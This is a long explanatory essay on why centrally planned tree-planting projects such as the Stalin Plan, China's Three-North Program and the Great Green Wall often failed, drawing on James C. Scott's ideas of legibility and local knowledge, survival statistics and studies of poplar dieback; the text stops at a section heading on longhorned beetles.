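# Why Top-Down Greening Megaprojects Failed and What AI Planners Would Repeat

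## What are greening megaprojects, and what is high modernism?

A greening megaproject is a centrally planned effort to plant or restore vegetation across a whole region, usually over millions of hectares. Governments have mostly started such projects in dry regions, to protect crops from hot winds, hold moving sand in place or stop desertification (the loss of productive land in dry climates). They usually use afforestation (planting trees on land that had none) and shelterbelts (long strips of trees planted across the prevailing wind). Large projects began in the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1930s and 1940s, and China, Algeria and the countries along the southern edge of the Sahara are still working on theirs.

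Many projects lost most of their trees or used more water than the land received, though some brought lasting benefits. That history matters again now that AI planners have arrived. These systems use optimization, machine learning or a language model to propose or decide what to plant where. Whether they would repeat the old mistakes depends on what those mistakes were. The best-known general account of failed central plans is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott. Its main examples are German spruce forests, Soviet collective farms and Tanzanian villages, not shelterbelts.

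### Five projects

President Franklin D. Roosevelt started the Great Plains Shelterbelt in 1934 in response to the dust storms of the Dust Bowl. By 1942, its foresters and local farmers had planted about 220 million trees in a zone 100 miles (160 kilometres) wide that ran from the Canadian border to northern Texas.

The Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature followed on 20 October 1948, after the drought of 1946 and a famine that killed at least a million people. In *The Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature*, the historian Paul Josephson gives its scale as 70,000 kilometres of shelterbelts on the steppe of the European USSR. The authorities abandoned the plan after Stalin's death in 1953.

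President Houari Boumediene launched Algeria's Green Dam in June 1970, according to Afrik21's *1 million hectares of steppe to be reforested by 2030*. Global Greens' *Revival of the green dam of Algeria* dates the start to 1973 and describes a 1,500-kilometre barrier meant to shield three million hectares of pasture from the Sahara. The government has since relaunched the project with a goal of one million hectares. Elbilad's *السد الأخضر* ("The Green Dam"), an Algerian news report from October 2026, put the area planted since 2023 at about 42,000 hectares.

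China's Three-North Shelterbelt Program, the largest of the five, began in 1978 and is due to end in 2050. It spans 13 provinces and 4.069 million square kilometres, where planners want to raise forest cover from 5.05 to 14.95 percent. These figures come from the Chinese account in the United Nations' *Good Practice on Implementing the UN Strategic Plan for Forests (2017-2030)* (2019). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that the sixth of the program's eight phases, now under way, is to cover about 49 million hectares (740 million mu).

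The African Union adopted the Great Green Wall in 2007. The first design was a wall of trees, 15 kilometres wide and 7,775 kilometres long, from Dakar on the Atlantic to Djibouti on the Gulf of Aden.

### How German foresters remade the forest

Scott begins with the officials who managed forests for early modern European states. They wanted revenue, so they valued a forest by a single number, the income from the timber cut each year. This number left out nearly everything that peasants took from the forest but the treasury could not turn into income, such as leaves for fodder, bark for medicines and tanning, twigs for kindling, and grazing under the trees.

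By the late eighteenth century wood was running short, and officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted better forecasts of how much their forests would yield. The older method was to divide a forest into as many plots as a tree took years to grow, and cut one plot a year. Returns were erratic because plots of equal size did not hold equal amounts of good timber. Between about 1765 and 1800 foresters turned to measurement. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot, carrying boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They tagged every tree with a nail, then subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number to get the count in each size class. Mathematicians used the geometry of the cone to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree (the *Normalbaum*) of each size contained, and checked their figures against real trees. Foresters could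 then multiply the count in each class by the standard volume, add up the classes, scale the total to the whole forest without examining the trees outside the sample plot, and apply a price.

The foresters, who until then had only described the forest, rebuilt it to fit their description. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows over large tracts. Such a stand matched the tables, and a crew with little training could work it from written instructions. Norway spruce, which is hardy and grows fast, became the standard tree. Scott remarks that neatness also came to be valued for its own sake, with inspectors judging a forest by how regular it looked and holding an untidy stand against the guard in charge.

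The method worked for a long time. One rotation, the span from planting to felling, could last eighty years, and the first rotation of spruce reversed the decline in the wood supply and raised the income from the land. Forestry schools abroad taught the method, and by the end of the nineteenth century it was the model for much of the world. Peasants had lost their grazing, food and medicines early on, but foresters had never included these in their tables. The foresters' own losses came with the second rotation. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, growth dropped by one or two of the classes foresters use to grade a site, and Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent.

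According to Scott, the first spruces had lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The new forest floor, cleared of litter and dead wood, did not replace the nutrients the trees took out. Insects that feed on spruce had plenty of food, and storms that would have spared part of a mixed forest could fell whole stands. Foresters kept planting a single species but tried to repair the damage piece by piece, putting up nest boxes for the birds that had lived in hollow trees and raising ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after.

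Applying this story to deserts requires some caution. A fall of 20 to 30 percent is serious but not a collapse, and it took about a century to show clearly, so the foresters who planted the first spruce had little chance of seeing their error. The story also doesn't involve a shortage of water, which is the first thing a planner in Algeria or Inner Mongolia has to deal with.

### Legibility, high modernism and local knowledge

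The foresters wanted what Scott calls legibility, the simplification of land or people into categories that an administrator can count, map and control from a distance. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers are other examples. Scott does not think legibility is sinister in itself, since no government could run public health or poor relief without it. The trouble starts when officials have the power to remake the land until it matches their map. The Soviet plan shows both the use of such categories and their limits. In *The Volga valley authority*, a contemporary account of the plan, the forester Raphael Zon reported that the plan included instructions on which trees and shrubs to plant on each of 19 types of soil. These instructions drew on decades of experimental planting and were far more careful than prescribing one tree for everywhere, but they still used only 19 categories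 for a territory that ran from Ukraine to the Urals.

High modernism is Scott's name for the belief that experts can redesign nature and society from above by scientific plan. Scott treats it as a faith because its followers claimed the authority of science without its doubt. The decree behind the Stalin Plan, the USSR Council of Ministers and Central Committee's *О плане полезащитных лесонасаждений* (1948) ("On the plan for field-protecting forest plantings"), is a good example. It states that science had proved that the steppe could give high and stable harvests. It aimed to secure those harvests in any weather and to improve the climate of whole regions with forest belts planted between 1950 and 1965. A new directorate in Moscow was to run the work and issue instructions binding on every ministry.

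They did have evidence. In the drought of 1946, a research institute on the steppe harvested 1.65 tonnes of winter wheat per hectare, while grain yields on the surrounding collective farms were three to four times lower. But the institute had combined shelterbelts with crop rotation, better ploughing, fertilizer and selected seed, so nobody could tell from the comparison how much the trees had contributed. It also gave little reason to expect that more than 77,000 collective farms would do as well as a research station.

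Such a plan leaves out local knowledge, the practical knowledge of a place held by those who live and work there. Scott calls it by the Greek word *metis*. An example is a herder's sense of which hollow will still have grass in a bad year. *High Modernism made our world*, an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell in Programmable Mutter, quotes Scott as saying that people acquire metis only by "long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks". Scott contrasts it with *techne*, knowledge that someone can write out in full as rules, such as a table of soil types. He argues that formal schemes always depend on informal know-how that their designers have not written down and could not. As proof, he cites the work-to-rule strike, in which workers bring a factory almost to a halt by doing exactly what the regulations require and nothing else.

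Farrell sees the planners' old confidence again in the trust that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs place in algorithms and objective functions. (An objective function is the quantity that an optimization program maximizes or minimizes; for the German foresters it would have been a steady volume of wood.) Farrell leaves open whether newer systems, such as large language models, will worsen or ease the problems that Scott described. A large language model simplifies the text it was trained on, but it is not techne, because it is not a set of rules, and it is not metis either.

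Scott argues that high modernism produces a catastrophe only in combination with three other conditions. High-modernist ideology gives a government the wish to remake a country, and the administrative ordering of nature and society gives it the capacity. The state must also be authoritarian and ready to use force to carry out the plan, and civil society must be too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse. Where planners had to bargain with organized citizens, as in parliamentary countries, Scott thinks high modernism could even spur reform.

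Scott is concerned with catastrophes on the scale of Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers. A dead plantation is a much smaller failure, so it helps to separate two of his claims when discussing greening megaprojects. The four conditions explain how a bad plan can spread over a whole country without anyone stopping it. The neglect of local knowledge is supposed to explain why the plan was bad, and a democratic government can neglect local knowledge too.

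The American and Soviet shelterbelts show why the distinction matters. Both governments had strips of trees planted on dry grassland to a central design, and Zon, the American project's former technical director, considered the Soviet methods well known and only their scale and speed sensational. The politics were quite different. On the Great Plains, the government paid farmers to plant and tend trees along the edges of their own land. Josephson writes that many Soviet scientists objected to parts of the plans to transform nature and risked official censure or their jobs by doing so. If the trees fared badly in both countries, authoritarian rule cannot be the whole reason, but it becomes a more likely cause if they fared badly only in the Soviet Union.

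### Four tests of success

People who disagree about these projects are often counting different things when they say how the trees fared.

The number of trees or hectares planted is the easiest figure to collect. It is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the goal of living vegetation that does some good. Soviet planners called for close to 34 billion seedlings in six years. Even a count of hectares can mislead. Zon took the plan's best-known figure, 5.7 million hectares, to mean the farmland that the shelterbelts would serve, with trees on 5 or at most 10 percent of it. Russian forestry literature has given the same number as the area of the plantings themselves, which would mean at least ten times as much forest.

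The number of trees alive after some years is a better measure, and the Soviet planners knew it. They offered collective farmers a bonus of ten days' labour credit per hectare if at least 80 percent of the trees survived the first year, and fifteen days' if more than 85 percent did. Another eight days' credit depended on survival in the second and third years. But three years is early in the life of an oak, which the planners preferred, and the German spruce would have passed a survival test like this for eighty years.

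Greening beyond what rainfall explains is harder to establish. Satellites measure greenness from reflected light, since living leaves absorb most red light and reflect much of the near-infrared. The most common index divides the difference between near-infrared and red by their sum, which gives a value near zero for bare soil and closer to one for dense leaves. Dry grassland turns green after good rains whether or not anyone has planted trees. Researchers therefore estimate how green a place should be given its rainfall, subtract that from the measured greenness, and look for a trend in the remainder. The remainder can still include irrigated crops or pasture recovering from grazing, so it limits how much greening a project can claim but does not prove that the project caused it. The Chinese account published by the United Nations lists a marked change in leaf area (the area of leaf above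 each square metre of ground) between 1982 and 2011 among the program's achievements, but a run of wetter years could also have raised that figure.

Benefit to residents means the crops, fodder, fuel, income and water they gain, minus the land and grazing they gave up for the trees. This test is the closest to the purpose of most projects and the hardest to run from a distance. According to the same Chinese account, shelterbelts surround 44.1 percent of the farmland in the Three-North region. The Institute of Applied Ecology's *China's Largest Forestry Eco-engineering Program Marks 45 Years, Study Evaluates Impact* (2025) summarizes a later assessment, which found that they effectively protect only 10 percent of the farmland.

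## Why did planners not use local knowledge or learn that trees were dying?

Collective farmers on the Soviet steppe, herders in northern Senegal and villagers in India's Himalayan foothills lived beside the new plantations and could see when seedlings died. They could have told planners, but officials in all three places kept planting for years. Contradicting officials was dangerous in the Soviet Union, but Senegal and India had no such terror, so fear cannot be the whole explanation.

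### Oaks in nests

The Stalin Plan began with knowledge of the steppe. In the nineteenth century, the soil scientist Vasily Dokuchaev had explained how climate, terrain and plant cover give rise to different soils. Between 1927 and 1941, according to Josephson, labourers planted more than 468,000 hectares of shelterbelts on collective farms. Another historian, Stephen Brain, credits the plan to foresters who had influence with Stalin. These "technocrats", as Brain calls them, were scientists, not farmers, but they knew the region and wanted to fit the planting to local conditions. They thought that new forest would cool and moisten the air of the south.

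Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a peasant family, rejected genetics, falsified data and promised quick results. In August 1948, two months before the decree on shelterbelts, his followers took over the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences with Stalin's approval, purged its geneticists and declared their doctrine the only Soviet biology. Lysenko also sat on the scientific committee that oversaw the new shelterbelt directorate, and pressed for planting trees in "nests".

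Foresters usually leave some distance between young trees because neighbours compete for water and light, but Lysenko argued that plants of the same species help each other. He had worked on close planting with kok-saghyz, a dandelion that yields rubber, and then extended the idea to oaks. Each group of oaks, called a nest, had one in the middle and four around it in the shape of a plus sign. Lysenko expected the crowded oaks to keep out weeds in the first years, and some of them to die later so that the main tree could grow, which he called self-thinning. The argument also had a political version, in which trees were natural collectivists and a lone tree resembled an exploited worker under capitalism.

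Crowded seedlings shade out weeds, and crowded stands thin themselves, so the theory may have sounded plausible even to people who knew forests. But stands thin because trees compete and some run short of light or water. On dry ground, every seedling in a nest can run short of water. The theory also made failure hard to recognize because it predicted that many of the young oaks would die. An inspector who found dead seedlings in a nest could attribute the deaths to self-thinning.

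The ecologist Vladimir Sukachev, one of Lysenko's opponents, recorded that by September 1951 every tree planted by the nest method in the Ural territories had died. His count covers one region and one method, and he had a motive to look for failures, but bias is unlikely to explain a total loss.

Planners had few ways to learn that trees were dying. Diggs (2023) reports in *Soviets Adopt Stalin's Plan for the Transformation of Nature* that the authorities barred the press from criticizing the project. Planting in 1949 ran well ahead of expectations, at 1.2 million acres (about 490,000 hectares), but by 1951 nearly half of those trees seemed to be dead. Overworked peasants had left many of them untended and short of water, and some were unsuited to their sites. Planting continued until Stalin's death, after which the government dismissed the committee in charge. Statistics on the shelterbelts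 stop in 1958.

Josephson recounts that in Hungary, which copied parts of the Soviet program, weather forecasts were a military secret, so farms ordered to grow cotton had to guess when to plant it.

### How many Soviet trees survived?

Published estimates of the losses range from half to nine tenths of the trees. Much of the spread comes from counting different things at different dates.

The best-supported estimate is that about half the trees died within the first few years. Diggs puts the loss at nearly 50 percent for trees planted in 1949, and Josephson writes that more than half of all seedlings from 1949 to 1953 died. Both estimates must come from Soviet records, in which officials often exaggerated their successes, so the real losses were, if anything, higher.

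Diggs also cites an estimate that only 10 percent of the plan's trees survived, without giving a date or method. This figure and the first could both be right, because many farms stopped tending their belts after 1953 and the trees could have kept dying for years. But without statistics after 1958, a proper count seems unlikely, so the 10 percent is best treated as an informed guess.

A third figure looks similar but includes land that was never planted. Diggs puts the surviving shelterbelts at about 1.2 million of the 15 million acres planned, or 8 percent. According to Josephson, planters completed 46 percent of the eight great belts and less than half of the total planned area, so the surviving belts would make up at least 16 percent of the land planted.

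Even the planned area is uncertain. If Zon read the plan correctly, it called for at most 570,000 hectares of trees, and the surviving belts would be most of what Stalin had asked for. His reading is unlikely, because the figure for 1949 would then mean that farm workers had almost completed a fifteen-year plan in its first full year.

The surviving trees were mostly in the wooded steppe and in moister regions such as Ukraine. Some collective farms with tree belts around their fields got better harvests because their land stored more water. The trees could not survive in the semi-desert, where shelter would have helped most.

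### The Great Green Wall in Senegal

Researchers in Senegal are free to check plantations using satellite images and publish what they find. Annah Lake Zhu, who studies environmental policy at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, and Amadou Ndiaye, an environmental scientist in Dakar, worked with three colleagues to check 36 planted plots. The plots cover 18,090 hectares, about 2 percent of the 817,500 hectares that Senegal has set out to restore. Zhu and Ndiaye explain in *Africa’s ‘Great Green Wall’ Is Stalling* (2025) that the team looked for greening since the planting, accounted for the greening expected from rainfall, and visited sites to interview staff and residents. Two plots had become much greener, but only one of the two had greened more than rainfall could explain.

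Satellite measurements of greenness could miss scattered young trees. Fassinou, Cesaro and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of Great Green Wall and Corporate plantations*, instead used an automated map of individual tree crowns to compare 30 Great Green Wall plots with the unplanted land within 5 kilometres of each. On average, the plots had 5.7 more trees per hectare than their surroundings, or about 1,400 extra trees on a median-sized plot of 252 hectares. Of the 30 plots, 23 had gained trees, but 12 showed no gain in the area covered by tree crowns. The comparison may slightly understate the gains from planting, because planters tend to avoid the hollows where water collects and trees naturally grow more densely.

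The two results fit together. Some of the planted trees are alive, but too few to make the land visibly greener from above.

Zhu and Ndiaye suggest two reasons why seedlings die. Nobody irrigates them, so even drought-resistant species die in large numbers after a weak rainy season. Cattle also eat or trample them wherever a fence has come down. At Koyli Alpha, workers planted thousands of acacias on a 600-hectare plot in 2012 and fenced it with kilometres of wire. The fence broke, there was too little money to repair it, and goats grazed the plot bare. Thirteen years later it looked like the land around it, according to allAfrica's *COP30* (2025), an investigation by the news agency The New Humanitarian. At Widou Thiengoly, reporters for the magazine *Geographical* met a family of herders who lived next to an acacia plantation and did not know it existed, as Bourdin, Trenchard and Misikir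 write in *Is the Great Green Wall a mirage of hope?* (2025).

In many cases, local people knew exactly what had gone wrong. Bourdin and colleagues describe Kadiar, where 175 villagers began farming a five-hectare plot in 2011 and planted citrus and mango trees. The profits went into a bank account for the farm and disappeared. Officials eventually stopped visiting, and all the trees died. Sixty kilometres to the north, someone with a budget turned down a request to pay for repairs to an acacia plantation's fence, and cattle destroyed the plantation.

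Ndiaye thinks the fences show a lack of interest in how people live there. Herders have moved animals through the Ferlo, the dry region where the plots lie, for thousands of years, and the French colonial administration tried and failed to settle them around boreholes. The herders have their own ways of conserving the land, but Ndiaye said in allAfrica's article that researchers have neglected these methods because they don't bring in much money. Residents near Koyli Alpha can no longer take their cattle into a fenced wildlife reserve that the project opened in 2017 and described as community-managed.

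Local skill could also have helped the plantations. The Irish Times' *Africa’s ‘Great Green Wall’ of trees struggles to take root* describes a more successful plot at Mbar Toubab under Amadour Isasow, who planted the first trees of the Wall in Senegal. Isasow dug long irrigation channels and planted the acacias partway into them, so that the short rainy season would not drown them. He works on contract, while the labourers on other plots get a daily wage. One plot proves little, but knowing how high in a channel to plant a tree is the kind of skill Scott called metis.

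### Pledges, payments and ceremonies

The missing money for fences was part of a much larger gap between pledges and payments. Donors pledged $870 million to the Great Green Wall between 2011 and 2019, and the participating countries reported receiving $149 million, about 17 percent, according to Mongabay (2025). Donors pledged a further $14.3 billion at a summit in Paris in 2021 and had paid out $2.5 billion of it by March 2023, again about 17 percent, according to Zhu and Ndiaye. Other accounts put the summit's total at $19 billion. Each project has to pass a long approval process at a funder such as the World Bank, and some governments have no agency ready to receive the funds or no way to distribute large sums locally.

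Some of the missing money was spent. The European Union told The New Humanitarian that it had contributed more than €1.54 billion between 2021 and 2023, including over €123 million for Chad. An official at Chad's Great Green Wall agency said that the country had never received any money from the summits. According to allAfrica, staff there explained that European money often goes straight to international charities and other organizations with their own projects. The agency is supposed to track progress on the ground, but it does not run many of the projects and can barely afford to visit its own sites.

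This leaves large gaps in the records. UNCCD's *Five years on, Great Green Wall Accelerator shows promise despite challenges* (2026), a progress report from the United Nations body on desertification, counts 389 projects in a new shared database, but fewer than 90 of them supply data on the common indicators. Those data show 1.66 million hectares under restoration, against a goal of 100 million by 2030. An earlier UN report had put the restored share at 4 percent in 2020, which would be about 4 million hectares. The Wall has probably not shrunk since then, because the later figure leaves out most of the projects and the two reports may define restoration differently.

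Another explanation, from Zhu and colleagues, is that planting and pledging are both forms of spectacle. They write, in a passage quoted by Mongabay, that both "remain in the realm of the 'spectacular'" and matter more as symbols than for their practical value. Ethiopia's government says that its Green Legacy Initiative, a separate campaign, planted 566 million trees in a single day, a claim that IDS, a British institute for development research, repeats cautiously. A planting day gives a minister something to announce, unlike maintenance work such as mending a fence. The idea is hard to test, because a donor who cared only about living trees might also hold ceremonies, but it does explain why money could be easier to find for new planting than for keeping old plantings alive.

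Zhu and Ndiaye found that the project did give residents gum arabic and desert dates to harvest, firebreaks, some health care, and jobs planting, guarding and working in nurseries in places with very little other work. Most of the jobs lasted only for the planting season.

### Decades of planting in Himachal Pradesh

Lack of money is a poor explanation for the limited effects of tree planting in Himachal Pradesh, a state in the Indian Himalaya with a reputation for good government. Its forest department has planted about 1.14 million hectares since 1950. Kangra, the district that researchers have studied most closely, has a long record of managing forests jointly with villagers, who have clear rights to use them. *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods* (Coleman, Schultz and colleagues, 2021) focuses on Kangra because planting should work there if it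 works anywhere in India.

They randomly picked 60 of the 181 *panchayats* (elected village governments) in part of the district and, with residents' help, mapped 430 plantations that the forest department had established between 1965 and 2018. They used satellite images from six years between 1991 and 2018 to measure what share of each plantation had tree crowns covering more than 40 percent of the ground, and what share was under broadleaf trees, which villagers prefer for firewood and fodder.

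To separate the effect of planting from everything else that changes a forest, they used an event study, a method that lines up plantations by age instead of by calendar year. The model was

y = α + f(τ) + θ + ε

where y is the forest cover of one plantation in one year and α is a constant. The term τ is the number of years since planting, which is negative for land that the department had not yet planted, and f(τ) is the effect of age that they wanted to measure. The term θ takes a separate value for each panchayat in each year, so it absorbs anything that affected the whole neighbourhood, such as a drought, and ε is the remaining error. Because plantations in the same panchayat started in different years, the researchers could compare land planted long ago with nearby land still waiting for its trees. They also allowed for slope, elevation, plantation size and distance from a road.

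If the planting had worked, forest cover should have risen in the years afterwards. Instead, the estimated effect was close to zero and slightly negative, and plantations more than 20 years old had no more canopy than new ones. The broadleaf share fell by about 10 percent over 20 years. Coleman and colleagues also checked whether planting had slowed an existing decline in forest cover, but they did not find a strong decline that levelled off after planting.

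Some seedlings may have survived despite this result. Much of the planting was on land that already had trees and little room for more. A plot whose crown cover rose from 10 to 35 percent would also count as unchanged, because it stayed below the 40 percent threshold. The earliest images are the hardest to classify. Still, two decades is long enough for a successful plantation to cross that threshold, and the department's stated aim was more forest.

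The team surveyed 2,400 households about their livelihoods. About 42 percent used at least one plantation for firewood, fodder or grazing, but only 9 percent described their dependence on plantations as medium or high. Most plantations served fewer than ten of the surveyed households for any one purpose. A plantation's age made little difference to how many households used it. On average, a 35-year-old plantation had 0.61 more firewood users in the sample than an 11-year-old one.

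A second study, *Predicting wasteful spending in tree planting programs in Indian Himalaya* (Rana, Fleischman and colleagues, 2022), traced $5.67 million that the forest department spent on 2,024 plantations between 2016 and 2019. The department does not normally release its planting budgets, but a state legislator had asked about them, and the law required the department to answer. About 38 percent of the money went to forests that already had more than 40 percent canopy cover. Only 14 percent went to open forest, where the researchers thought planting would do the most good. The remaining 48 percent went to land with few or no trees, much of it too poor or too contested to keep them.

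Rana and colleagues conclude that the department wasted more than half of its spending. Part of their argument rests on a weak machine-learning model that predicts where tree cover will be lost. The model was right 64 percent of the time overall, but only half the time for forests that had not lost cover. The 38 percent spent in fairly dense forest is firmer evidence of waste, because that figure comes directly from budget records and forest maps. Whether planting on bare land is a mistake depends on the site. Another study of the state, covered in Eos' *The Limits to Tree Planting in the Indian Himalayas*, suggests that the government should stop assuming that all land without forest suits trees.

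Villagers' knowledge had little influence on which forests got money or which trees the department planted. The state had set up cooperative societies in the 1940s and 1950s so that villagers could help run forests, but the forests under these societies received 1.14 percent of the funds. Villagers value the ban oak for both fodder and firewood, but the department planted 2,494 hectares of it between 1950 and 2017, compared with 285,628 hectares of chir pine, a timber tree, although the state has banned commercial felling since 1986.

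### Trees planted as a target

Officials in all these places had to report how much they had planted. The Soviet ministries had quotas. The Great Green Wall has reported trees planted and land set aside for regrowth. Zhu and Ndiaye point out that such land generally counts toward the 100 million hectares even if the trees never grow. Algeria still announces progress on its Green Dam in hectares planted. Indian foresters have annual targets. A researcher interviewed in Mongabay-India's *Why India's tree planting programmes are falling short* (2026) blames these targets for the failures because officials set them without regard to local conditions or the results of earlier programs.

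The number of trees planted is a reasonable proxy for new forest as long as nobody's budget or career depends on it. Once it becomes the target, officials can raise the number without growing more forest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control.

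A small example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a forester has $90,000. Planting a seedling costs $1, and guarding and watering it for a few years costs another $2. Without this care 10 percent of the seedlings survive, and with it 60 percent do. If the forester spends everything on planting, the annual report will show 90,000 seedlings, and 9,000 trees will live. If the forester pays for care as well, the report will show only 30,000 seedlings, but 18,000 trees will live. In general, care yields more living trees whenever

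s₁ / (p + c) > s₀ / p

where p is the cost of planting a seedling, c is the cost of caring for it, and s₀ and s₁ are the survival rates without and with care. An official whose superiors look only at the number planted has no reason to work this out.

The official also has little use for what local people know. A herder can say where the cattle pass in April, and a villager can say which fence will be down by the next monsoon. This knowledge helps trees survive, but the official does not report survival. Local knowledge may even make the target harder to meet if it shows that a site is unsuitable. Coleman and colleagues suggest that the incentives also affect the choice of species. Foresters who expect nobody to look after the trees may choose species that are of little use to villagers because they think these will survive neglect.

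The problem is worse because foresters often check survival after three to five years, if at all, while a forest takes decades to grow. By then the donor's project has closed and the official who planted the trees may have moved on. Some trees fail later still, as poplars did in northern China.

Coleman and colleagues list incentives as one possible explanation among several, and Rana and colleagues argue for this explanation without testing it. None of these studies compared foresters paid for planting with similar foresters paid for survival. The Soviet plan, which offered collective farmers a bonus for tree survival, is the closest thing to a test, and about half of the trees still died. The bonus could not relieve drought in the semi-desert or give exhausted peasants more time. It also gave farms a reason to overstate survival.

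Fassinou and colleagues also studied 12 private plots in Senegal whose owners grow acacias to sell gum arabic, and so earn nothing from a dead tree. These plots had gained 61 more trees per hectare than their surroundings, over ten times the gain on the Great Green Wall plots. The owners' interest in living trees is an obvious explanation, and it would also apply to the farmers in Niger who protect trees that sprout in their own fields. But the private plots lie in different districts, fewer livestock pass through some of them, and rainfall varies across the region, so ownership may account for only part of the difference.

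One remedy is to measure early indicators that predict how a plantation will fare later. *Predicting the long-term social and ecological impacts of tree-planting programs* (2021) proposes indicators for community plantations in northern India and checks them against long-term results. They would let a government see problems while it could still act. But if budgets depended on them, officials would again have a reason to improve the indicators instead of the forest.

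## Why did planners plant single species in rows, and how did the stands fare?

Officials who had to report how much they had planted needed a tree that was cheap, easy to raise and quick to show results. In northern China they mostly chose poplar. By the early 2000s the country had about 6.6 million hectares of poplar plantations, more than the rest of the world combined, according to *Current situation of research and control on Poplar Longhorned Beetle* (Luo, Wen and Xu, 2003).

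### Reasons for planting one species

Poplar is easy to multiply because a shoot cut from a living tree takes root in damp soil, so nobody has to collect and germinate seed. Cuttings from one parent are clones and grow at much the same rate, so an agency can issue one set of instructions on spacing, pruning and felling for a whole county.

Hou Yuanzhao, a forestry expert interviewed in Dialogue Earth's *Is China's "Green Great Wall" set to fall?*, adds that the Three-North program began in poor, treeless places where anything was an improvement, and planners wanted quick results. Poplar also survives burial by drifting sand. In one county in Shanxi, where sand could cover a house overnight, the township heads all wanted it. Luo and colleagues also found that few native trees grew quickly in such conditions and that local people accepted poplar, so local preference sometimes matched the central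 plan.

Markets can produce single-species stands without a plan. In Shandong, an eastern province outside the program, farmers felled the mixed trees along the riverbanks in the 1980s and have planted only poplar there since, the botanist Jiang Gaoming writes in *China’s “green deserts”*. Factories peel poplar into thin sheets for cheap furniture and fittings, and pay nearly as much for it as for timber that grows far more slowly.

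These reasons explain the single species but not the rows. Shelterbelts stand in rows to block the wind. The Gansu Forestry and Grassland Bureau (2025), in *甘肃省“三北”工程建设技术细则* ("Detailed technical rules for the Three-North program in Gansu"), tells planters in windy areas to run the main belts at right angles to the most damaging wind, usually 15 to 20 tree heights apart. Rows are also easy to inspect, since an inspector can walk along one and count the gaps.

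Scott also claims that planners came to like the look of order. This is harder to test, because planners would plant the same rows whether they wanted easy inspection or loved straight lines. The Gansu rules, for example, require new field belts to have 90 percent survival at first, 85 percent after three years, and a neat appearance. If a belt's cross-section resembles a pitched roof, the rules also require foresters to cut out all the shrubs and small trees flanking it, so that it becomes a rectangle. The shape of a belt affects how it slows the wind, so this requirement could have a practical purpose even though it looks like a passion for tidiness. Jiang compares China's planted trees to soldiers on parade, but this describes how they look, not why anyone planted them that way. The practical reasons are enough to explain why planners chose poplar, though a taste for order may have made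 it harder to give up.

### The dying poplars of Zhangbei

Zhangbei County, on a cold plateau in Hebei province at about 1,300 metres, gets about 380 millimetres of rain and snow a year. Its shelterbelts are part of Beijing's defence against sandstorms. *Drought-Affected Populus simonii Carr. Show Lower Growth* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) reports that 79.5 percent of the county's 102,000 hectares of shelterbelt had dieback, in which the top of a tree dies while the lower branches still carry leaves. On 33.2 percent of the area, the trees were dead or nearly dead.

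The team felled 54 poplars at three sites to find out when the trees had begun to fail. All had grown from cuttings planted in 1976. A third were healthy, a third had lost about half their shoots, and a third were dead. The width of each annual ring shows how much a tree grew that year, and the carbon in the ring shows how short of water the tree was.

Leaves take in carbon dioxide through pores called stomata, and lose water through the same pores. A small part of the carbon in the air is carbon-13, which is slightly heavier than ordinary carbon-12, and leaves take up less of it. When a tree partly closes its stomata to save water, carbon dioxide runs low inside the leaf. The leaf then uses more of the carbon-13 it would otherwise have left, and so the wood formed that year contains more of it. From this the team calculated intrinsic water-use efficiency, the carbon a leaf gains for a given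 opening of its stomata:

iWUE = Cₐ(b − Δ) / [1.6(b − a)]

Here Cₐ is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and Δ is how strongly the tree discriminated against carbon-13. The constant a (4.4 parts per thousand) is the discrimination from diffusion through the stomata, and b (27 parts per thousand) is the discrimination from the enzyme that captures the carbon. The factor 1.6 allows for water vapour diffusing faster than carbon dioxide. A sharp rise in efficiency can mean that a tree is keeping its stomata shut and growing little, so it isn't necessarily a sign of health.

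The trees that stayed healthy, those that later died back and those that later died all grew equally well in their first ten years, so a survival check at that point would have found nothing wrong. Between 1986 and 1995, the two failing groups formed narrower rings than the healthy trees. In the drought of 1997, only 245 millimetres of precipitation fell. From 1996 to 2005 the failing trees had clearly higher water-use efficiency than the healthy ones, and from 2006 the trees that would soon die had the highest of all. Those trees were dead by 2013.

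Drought was probably not the whole cause, because the failing trees had fallen behind in growth about ten years before the isotopes showed any difference in water stress. Something else may have weakened them first, and soil is a good candidate. In *Deep soil water deficit causes Populus simonii Carr degradation*, Liang, Xin and colleagues (2022) measured soil moisture down to 160 centimetres from May 2018 to December 2021 under healthy, lightly degraded, moderately degraded, severely degraded and dead poplars.

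The upper 80 centimetres of soil held more water under dead trees (128 millimetres) than under healthy ones (95 millimetres), presumably because dead trees no longer drew on it. The deeper soil did not recover in the same way. It had a dried layer with a water content of only about 9 to 12 percent, and healthy trees had significantly more usable water at that depth than dead or badly degraded ones. Liang and colleagues attribute this difference to coarser, denser soil under the dead and degraded trees, which holds less water. Because they compared different places, not the same place before and after planting, it is hard to separate the effect of the trees' water use from that of poor soil. But the pattern is consistent with planners having planted one species on good and bad soil alike.

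In 2013, the State Forestry Administration offered a simpler explanation, saying that 90 percent of the dying trees on the plateau had reached old age. Hou agrees that poplars grown from cuttings usually die after 30 or 40 years, while those grown from seed can live for more than a century. *Morphological trait as a determining factor for Populus simonii Carr. to survive*, another study of Zhangbei, describes the question as open. It found that growth slowed after 2000, as the trees matured, and that the drought of 1999 to 2001 was not the worst they had lived through. Age alone cannot explain why some trees died while others planted in the same year stayed healthy, but it could have left all of them less able to survive a drought.

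Foresters could have replaced the belts in stages, but Hou says that strict forest protection from the late 1990s made local officials afraid to fell anything, even dead trees. Gansu's rules now let foresters renew a failing belt in parts, five to eight years apart, so that some shelter always remains.

### Longhorned beetles

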